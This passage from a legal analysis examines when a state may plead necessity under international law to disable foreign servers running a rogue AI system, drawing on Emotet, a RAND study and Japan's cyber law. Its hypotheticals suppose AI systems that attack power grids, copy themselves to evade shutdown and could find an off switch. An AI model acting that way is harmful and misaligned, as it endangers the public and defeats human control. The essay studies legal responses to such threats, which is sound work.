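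A state with 40 minutes can run only the quick test. It has almost no alternatives, but it would be disabling a foreign server on even odds, and a court that demands far more than a possibility would probably reject the plea. A state with 12 hours can run both tests, which gives it better evidence of the peril, but it also has time to call the provider.

The International Law Commission's commentary requires the peril to be clearly established by the evidence "reasonably available at the time". Very little evidence is available in 40 minutes, so the acting state need not produce a full forensic report, but the evidence it has must still establish the peril clearly. Paddeu and Waibel object that this standard is impossible to meet in many situations of risk and uncertainty. Their criticism is strong where nobody can calculate the probabilities, as in a financial crisis, but weaker where engineers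 could settle the point with a three-hour test and the state did not wait for the result.

Some dangers are also easy to prove quickly. In Lahmann's pipeline example, the pressure readings alone show that the pipe will soon burst. An AI system that has already opened half the circuit breakers in a region leaves similar evidence. The danger is hardest to prove when the state has to predict what a system will do next from what it has done so far. The less time the state then claims to have, the stronger its evidence must be, because it is using the same estimate both to establish the peril and to rule out the alternatives.

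### Time the state wasted

A state can also run out of alternatives through its own fault. It may have argued for hours about what to do, or never found out how to reach the provider. According to Lahmann, Paddeu and Waibel hold that the "only way" condition takes into account only the means available when the peril materialised, not those the state would have had with more foresight.

*Necessity Historically Considered*, a paper on the ethics of self-defence, takes a very different view. It argues that a person's duty to choose the least harmful defence begins once there is a solid presumption that an attack will come, which may be long before it does. Someone who then fails to acquire or keep a mild option may be unable to satisfy necessity later, even by using the least harmful defence left. Applied to states, this would mean that a government that neglected to prepare could never meet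 the "only way" condition in that emergency. No court is known to have gone so far, and the rule would be harsh on the people who depend on the grid.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the tribunal is careful about when it starts counting the time available. In the invented example, the state learns of an imminent attack at hour 0, but its ministers argue until hour 9. On the 12-hour estimate, one hour then remains before the last safe start, and the provider needs three. The state cannot say that the provider was too slow, because the peril was already imminent at hour 0, when the provider was still an alternative. If the count started only when the ministers decided, a government could eliminate every alternative by deciding late.

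The clock should therefore start when the state had enough evidence to recognise that the peril was grave and imminent. It is reasonable for a cabinet to deliberate for 40 minutes before approving an attack on foreign servers, but not for the state to lose hours to a quarrel between two ministries. This approach fits Paddeu and Waibel's view, because it counts only means that the state had after the peril materialised.

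### Preparations the state never made

A state's neglect before the peril became imminent, such as never getting an emergency telephone number for the provider, does not defeat the plea under the "only way" condition. But it may defeat the plea under Article 25(2)(b), which denies it to states that contributed to the situation of necessity.

The Danube judgment shows how a state's earlier decisions can count against it. Hungary had signed the 1977 treaty after many scientific studies. It asked to slow the works down in 1983 and to speed them up in 1989, then suspended them three months later. Partly because of these decisions, the Court found that Hungary had contributed to its own predicament.

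A missing telephone number can arguably contribute to a state of necessity, even if it did not create the AI system or cause the attack. The Court also quoted the Commission's earlier definition of a state of necessity as the situation of a state whose "sole means" of protecting its interest is to break an obligation. On that definition, the lack of other means is part of the situation, so a state that caused the lack has contributed to the situation. This is a good argument, although neither the Court nor the Commission applied the definition in this way.

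The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, by contrast, takes a lenient view of poorly protected networks. Lahmann found no clear reasons for this view and cited against it a 2004 General Assembly resolution that called on states to have emergency warning networks, crisis communication networks, exercises and contingency plans. The resolution is not binding, but it makes it hard to call such preparations an unusual demand, and doing so is getting harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

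If the rule on contribution did not cover missing preparations, the worst-prepared states would have the greatest freedom to disable servers abroad, because they would have the fewest contacts and so the fewest alternatives to try. But if the rule were very broad, hardly any state could plead necessity. *On the Necessity of Necessity Measures* points out that states have usually contributed to their economic crises in some way, and that their mistakes are much easier to see afterwards. In its view, the contribution test is sensible for such crises only where the state's behaviour was egregious.

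The Commission required the contribution to be substantial. But it worded the bar more categorically than the similar ones for force majeure and distress because it wanted necessity to be narrower. Paddeu and Waibel would also require some fault, such as negligence. According to Lahmann, earlier drafts of the Articles mentioned fault but the final commentary does not, and investment tribunals disagree about it. Requiring fault would be fairer to poor countries, which may lack emergency contacts because they have few trained staff.

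A careless state should lose the plea only if its carelessness deprived it of an alternative. Suppose that a contact number agreed in advance would have cut the provider's response time from three hours to 15 minutes. In a 6-hour window, the lack of a number doesn't matter, because the provider can respond in time anyway. In the 40-minute window, where the state can't safely start later than minute 20, it does matter, because the provider could have responded in time only if the number had been agreed.

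Whether that contribution is substantial should depend on how obvious the need for an emergency contact was. A government without one at one of the world's three largest cloud companies could hardly call this a minor oversight, but it would simply be unlucky if the server belonged to a small hosting firm its officials had never heard of.

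## Limiting the act and proving it was the only way

A state that has run out of alternatives may disable the servers, but only as far as the danger requires. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that the plea does not cover conduct "going beyond what is strictly necessary". The state therefore has to justify how much it switched off and for how long, as well as its decision to act.

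On that wording, the plea of necessity may still excuse part of an operation that went too far. If the state paused sixty machines when ten would have been enough, the plea could cover the ten and leave the state responsible for the other fifty. But if it wiped all sixty when pausing them would have worked, it did more than necessary to every machine, and the plea covers none of the operation. Even in the first case, a tribunal might refuse to separate the ten from the fifty. In its opinion on the Israeli wall, the International Court of Justice considered the chosen route as a whole and did not excuse any section of it.

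### From one process to a whole data centre

The options run roughly from the least to the most intrusive:

| Step | What stops | How easily the state can undo it | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one process | The AI program, while other software keeps running | In seconds | The system restarts the program |
| Suspend one account | The customer's logins and usually its machines | In minutes | The programs keep running, or the system uses several accounts |
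| Cut a machine's connection | All traffic to and from it, including that of other customers who share it | In minutes | The system can continue from neighbouring machines |
| Shut down a cluster | A group of machines that work together | In hours, with unsaved work lost | The machines would restart with the system still on them |
| Wipe the cluster | Everything stored there | Only from backups, if they exist | The system can move to any machine in the building |
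| Disable the data centre | Every customer's service | In hours or days | |

The order is only rough, because an operation that stops very little may still require a deep intrusion. To suspend one account from outside, the cyber unit may have to break into the management system that controls every customer's machines, whereas cutting one machine's connection may take much less access. The state should compare what each option would stop and which systems the unit would have to enter.

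Before taking a more severe step, the state must have a reason to think the milder one is inadequate. It may have tried the milder step and found that it failed, or its engineers may be able to explain why it would fail. Wiping may be more certain to work, but that is not a sufficient reason, since larger operations nearly always are. The state does not have to try every step in turn, however. If stopping one process would alert the system and let it copy itself within a minute, the state can begin by cutting the connection, as long as it has evidence that the system would do this.

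Reversible steps come first mainly because the state may be wrong. If its analysts are 90% sure that they have found the right machine, one such operation in ten will hit an innocent customer. That customer might lose an hour's work if the server is paused, but years of records if it is wiped. Even an hour's pause may do permanent harm that restarting the server cannot undo, for example if the server dispatches ambulances.

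### When the operation has to end

Under Article 27, the duty to respect the host state's sovereignty returns "if and to the extent that" the emergency has ended. The Commission added "to the extent" to cover emergencies that fade gradually. If the state shut down a cluster of 200 machines and found two hours later that the system had been using only eight, it would have to release the other 192 at once, even if the eight were still dangerous.

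An operation can also stop being the only way after it has begun. If the host state's police reach the data centre three hours after the shutdown and can keep the machines offline themselves, the acting state should hand over to them and withdraw. It should also remove any software its cyber unit used to get in. On the French view of sovereignty, a back door left for later use would itself be a breach, with no emergency to excuse it. Article 30 requires a state to end a continuing breach.

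The cyber unit can design the operation to end automatically. For example, the shutdown can expire after 12 hours unless an official renews it and gives fresh reasons. The machines would then come back even if the unit had lost contact with them.

### How police removed Emotet

Emotet was malware whose operators rented out access to infected computers, often to ransomware gangs. According to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), in a single week authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, which included several hundred servers around the world.

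The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains how police reached the roughly 1.6 million infected computers. Police forces outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a file they had written. Infected computers elsewhere were due to download the file during a routine Emotet update, and it then stopped the criminals from communicating with those computers. The file did not touch the owners' information or remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

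SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that a police file later uninstalled Emotet, at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by each computer's clock. The delay gave owners nearly three months to look for other malware before the traces of Emotet disappeared.

The police changed computers in many countries, and some of the governments concerned may not have agreed. The FBI warned more than 20 American hosting providers about compromised addresses, and its representatives abroad notified authorities in more than 50 countries. Those warnings concerned servers at hosting companies and were not requests for consent. No participating government is known to have pleaded necessity, so the operation is not a precedent for Article 25. It is still a good example of restraint, because the police first cut one link, from servers they could lawfully control, and did nothing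 else to the computers.

A host state could cite the Emotet case to argue that an acting state had another option. Dark Reading reported that two of the botnet's three main control centres were in the Netherlands, where Dutch police could deal with them under Dutch law. If an AI system also depends on a few control servers, the countries that host them may be able to stop it without anyone breaking into a foreign network. The acting state can answer that such cooperation takes time, as German investigators had been working on Emotet since August 2018.

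The success also did not last. In November 2021, TrickBot, the criminal network that had survived Microsoft's campaign a year earlier, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it still controlled.

### Whether the operation would work

Disabling some of the servers may protect nothing if copies are running elsewhere, and an act that cannot protect the interest is not a "way" of safeguarding it. Like a partial remedy, a partial shutdown is worth much less against a blackout than against theft. Suppose that each of forty copies has an independent 10% chance of shutting down the power grid:

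| Copies disabled | Copies left | Chance that at least one shuts down the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98.5% |
| 12 | 28 | 94.8% |
| 36 | 4 | 34.4% |
| 39 | 1 | 10.0% |

Disabling the first twelve copies reduces the danger by less than four percentage points, while disabling the last three in the table reduces it by 24. A state that can reach only twelve copies therefore has a weak plea of necessity, however terrible a blackout would be. If it can reach 39, the first twelve are worth disabling too, because the later shutdowns would achieve much less without them.

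A tribunal should hold the operation to the same standard the state applied to the alternatives. For example, a government that rejected a filter because it would stop only 60% of the attacks cannot defend an operation that stopped 30% of them.

A partial success may still be enough if it gains time. If twelve copies have already entered the grid's control network and the others would need eight hours to follow, disabling the twelve gives providers and host governments eight hours to deal with the rest. The acting state would have to show that somebody was able to use those hours.

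Acting in several countries at once can determine whether an operation succeeds. Suppose one cyber unit can disable 10 copies an hour, and the surviving copies double by the end of each hour. If there are 40 copies at the start, there will be 60 after the first hour, 100 after the second and 180 after the third. Four such units acting together would disable all 40 in the first hour.

A state should also not begin a simultaneous operation unless it has a realistic plan for stopping enough copies to prevent the harm. If ten countries host copies, any one of which can do the harm, and the state cannot reach those in two of the countries, intruding on the other eight will probably achieve nothing except to alert the system.

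### RAND's study of global options

In a RAND paper, Vermeer studied what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. The paper covers only measures that one government could take quickly and with global effect. It leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to data centres, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to an operation against a few known servers.

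The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres might be better protected than most buildings. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

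A second measure is to shut down the internet. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses relies on 13 root servers run by 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because many other machines keep copies of the directory, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

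The third measure is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer considered such tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but also highly speculative.

None of the three options would easily satisfy Article 25. The explosions and the internet shutdown would seriously damage essential interests of many other states, and might not stop the AI. Software that spreads by itself could be less destructive, but the acting state would not know in advance which computers or countries the software would enter, so it could hardly show that each intrusion was strictly necessary. An off switch would help to limit the operation, and the law seems to require one, but Vermeer warns that the rogue AI might discover the switch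 and use it, which could make the operation fail.

In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complained that people suggest "wild options" without considering how well they would work. Where the targets are known, the RAND paper favours narrower measures, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres. It also recommends that governments agree on local and national responses before a crisis. States would then probably need to plead necessity less often, because more hosts would be ready to act themselves.

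### Hindsight, reasonableness or a margin of appreciation

The committee in the ICSID case on *Enron* asked about lesser breaches and weak alternatives, and also about who decides whether an alternative existed and by what test. It described three possibilities. The tribunal could rely on everything it knows by the date of its award. It could ask what a reasonable and suitably qualified decision-maker would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Or it could give the state a "margin of appreciation" and ask only whether the state could reasonably have thought that it had no alternative. The committee did not choose between them.

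Three invented cases show how much depends on the choice:

| Facts | Full hindsight | Reasonable decision-maker | Margin of appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's emergency line goes unanswered. An engineer was in the building and could have disconnected the server. | The plea fails | The plea succeeds | The plea succeeds |
| The state never calls the provider. Emails found later show that it would have refused to help. | The plea succeeds | The plea probably fails | The plea probably fails |
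| Qualified experts are evenly split on whether the provider can act in time. It could have. | The plea fails | Uncertain, and the state has the burden of proof | The plea probably succeeds |

Judging the act in hindsight usually counts against the acting state, but in the second case it excuses a government that made no effort. Both sides therefore have good reason to reject it.

Whether the act was the only way should arguably be judged on the evidence reasonably available at the time, as the peril is. The state has to predict both whether the system will attack and whether the provider would stop it, and it would be strange to use hindsight to judge only the second prediction. There is some textual support for doing so, since Article 25 requires that the act in fact be the only way, and paragraph 16 of the commentary mentions evidence "reasonably available at the time" only for the peril.

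In *Necessity 20 Years On*, Paddeu and Waibel also argue that tribunals should avoid hindsight when assessing both the peril and the "only way" condition. Lahmann, summarising their work, adds that even judges who try to avoid hindsight can easily slip into it. The risk is greater in cyber cases because engineers can often reconstruct an incident almost minute by minute. A judge who has seen the reconstruction may find it hard to believe that the right telephone number was not obvious at the time.

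Later evidence should still be considered, because it can show what the state would have found if it had looked, or that its officials knew more than they admitted. But an alternative that no competent official could have discovered in time should not be held against the state.

The margin of appreciation, by contrast, defers too much to the state. *Standard of Review*, an encyclopedia entry on international procedure, describes a range from total deference to fresh review. The European Court of Human Rights regularly gives governments a margin, but most other international tribunals have refused to do so or have accepted the idea only in name. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice called the test of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective" and said it left no room for "any measure of discretion". It would be odd to give a state more discretion when it pleads necessity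 for intruding on a country that has done nothing wrong.

The reasonable decision-maker test is the fairest of the three. Because the committee wrote "appropriately qualified", a minister who honestly believed that nobody could stop the server fails the test if any network engineer would have suggested calling the provider.

Lawyers also have to ask their experts the right questions. In *Enron*, the two sides had apparently not argued about the legal test by the time the tribunal adopted Edwards's answer. An acting state should argue for a test at the start of the case, then ask its engineers what the provider could have done, how long it would have taken and who could have known that at the time.

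### Does a prepared plan deserve the benefit of the doubt?

To guard against hindsight, Lahmann suggests giving the benefit of the doubt to a state that openly followed a prepared plan, even if later analysis finds that a milder measure would have worked. If the plan included a clear assessment of each measure's risks before the incident, a tribunal could also start by assuming that disabling the foreign server was the last resort.

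This would reward preparation and give judges firmer evidence than officials' memories. It would also be easy to abuse. A government could write a plan that requires only a call to the provider and a five-minute wait before wiping the server. It could also leave out the host state, or change the plan on the night of the attack. Following a plan like that proves only that the state did what it had always intended to do.

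A tribunal could prevent most of this by asking four things about the plan:

- Did it exist before the incident? The state can prove this without revealing the contents by publishing a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word.
- Did it include every kind of alternative, including the host government, the provider, the developer and defences at home?
- Were its waiting times realistic? If exercises showed that the provider needs three hours, a five-minute wait is a pretence.
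- Did the state depart from it, and why? A good reason, such as evidence that the system was about to move, should not count against the state.

Even a good plan should not excuse a mistake that was obvious at the time. If the provider calls during the emergency and offers to disconnect the server in ten minutes, the state has to accept, even if it had planned a different next step. The state should get the benefit of the doubt only for alternatives that became known later.

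Fairness is also a problem. Rich states can afford detailed plans and regular exercises, and are the most likely to have cyber units that can disable servers remotely. The state whose sovereignty they breach may be much poorer. A tribunal that gives the acting state the benefit of the doubt should therefore insist on seeing the plan and let the host state challenge it.

### Japan's approval procedure

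Japan's parliament passed legislation containing part of such a procedure on 16 May 2025 (*New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*). The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* describes the police procedure as it stood in the bill. The head of the National Police Agency designates qualified officers. If they detect a suspected cyberattack and need to act immediately to prevent serious harm, they may enter the system involved, identify the malware and neutralise the threat.

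The officers need prior approval from an independent oversight commission, except in an emergency, when they may notify the commission afterwards. If the system is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister beforehand. The military, called the Self-Defense Forces, handles particularly sophisticated attacks, according to The Record.

These powers have applied since 1 October 2026, but other parts of the law are still being phased in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan’s New Active Cyber Defense Law* said the government's new powers to analyse communications data were expected to take effect within two and a half years, or by late 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law* also gave 2027 as the year the whole law would take effect.

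The procedure could produce valuable evidence for a plea of necessity, because an independent commission has to consider the request and its file would show what the police knew and when. But the emergency exception applies in exactly the cases where a state is most likely to plead necessity. If the commission hears about the operation only afterwards, its approval is weak evidence that there was no other way.

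Consulting the foreign minister is not the same as contacting the host state, although the minister is well placed to contact it. A record that the ministry called the host state's duty officer at 15.10 would help Japan far more than one showing that the police had consulted the ministry.

The police can also satisfy the domestic test without satisfying Article 25, because immediate action may be needed to prevent serious harm even when the provider could take that action. Japan accepted in 2021 that a state may plead necessity under the conditions of Article 25, so it would still have to show that the provider could not have acted. Under Article 32, a state cannot use its own law to justify failing to end a breach or make reparation.

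Japan Press Weekly objects that the authorities may neutralise servers they merely consider suspicious, even if Japan is not under attack. This objection is sound as far as necessity is concerned, because suspicion of a server does not establish a grave and imminent peril. Japan Press Weekly also objects that neutralising servers abroad could be a preemptive act of war. That is exaggerated, because few states would call a brief, reversible shutdown an act of war.

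### A sample decision record

The acting state needs a record that its officials make during the emergency. In this invented example, an AI system is using two rented machines abroad to attack a power grid. The engineers think it could cause a blackout from 22.00. Disabling the machines remotely takes an hour and the cyber unit wants an hour in reserve, so the latest safe time to start is 20.00.

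| Time | Step taken | Reply or result | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.00 | Two teams of analysts examine the attack separately | Both find that the system has working logins for the grid's control network | Peril established; logs saved |
| 14.10 | Networks block the two machines' addresses | The system returns through other addresses in nine minutes | Blocking continues but is not enough |
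| 14.15 | Call to the provider's emergency line | 14.50: it will act only on a local court order, and the court opens at 09.00 | Too late |
| 14.20 | Calls to the host state's duty officer, embassy and response team, asking them to disconnect the machines or consent; deadline 19.45 | 18.30: no decision before 09.00 | Too late; request stays open |
| 14.30 | Call to the developer | 15.40: somebody has copied the weights, so it cannot stop the system | Developer confirms that this version needs both machines to run |
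| 16.00 | Grid operator tests isolation and manual control | Isolation disables the safety systems; only 150 of the 400 staff needed are available | Would itself black out the region, including hospitals |
| 19.45 | All calls repeated; analysts review the estimate | No change | No alternative left |
| 20.00 | Minister approves cutting both machines' connections until 10.00 | | Stopping the process failed in a test, as it restarts; wiping is unnecessary |
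| 20.50 | Cyber unit cuts the connections | The attack stops; no other customer loses service | Operation worked |
| 20.55 | Host state and provider told what was done and how to reverse it | 09.30: provider secures the machines under a court order | Unit restores the connections and removes its access at 09.35 |

Small changes to this record would defeat the plea. If the minister had given the order at 17.00, the host state would still have had almost three hours to answer, and only new evidence could explain the hurry. If the row for the developer were missing, nobody could be sure that disabling two machines would stop the system. Without the test at 16.00, the acting state would have only the operator's opinion that isolation was impossible, and the host state would bring an expert who disagreed.

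An entry in the record such as "provider unable to assist" is almost worthless unless it includes who spoke for the provider, what they were asked to do and why they could not do it in time. The state also has to record why it rejected the next milder form of the operation. If the minister had approved wiping the machines and written only "to be safe", the host state could point out that simply disconnecting them would have worked.

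Officials will be tempted to make the record look better afterwards. The state can guard against this by immediately sending a digital fingerprint of each new entry to an independent body, such as a court or an oversight commission. A tribunal could then check whether anyone had changed an entry. Officials can still make corrections if they add them as new entries with their own times.

Secrecy may leave the largest gap in a state's proof. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. This does little to help a state that pleads necessity, because it has to prove its own defence. If its only evidence that the provider could not act is a file it will not show the judges, they will have to decide the case without that evidence.
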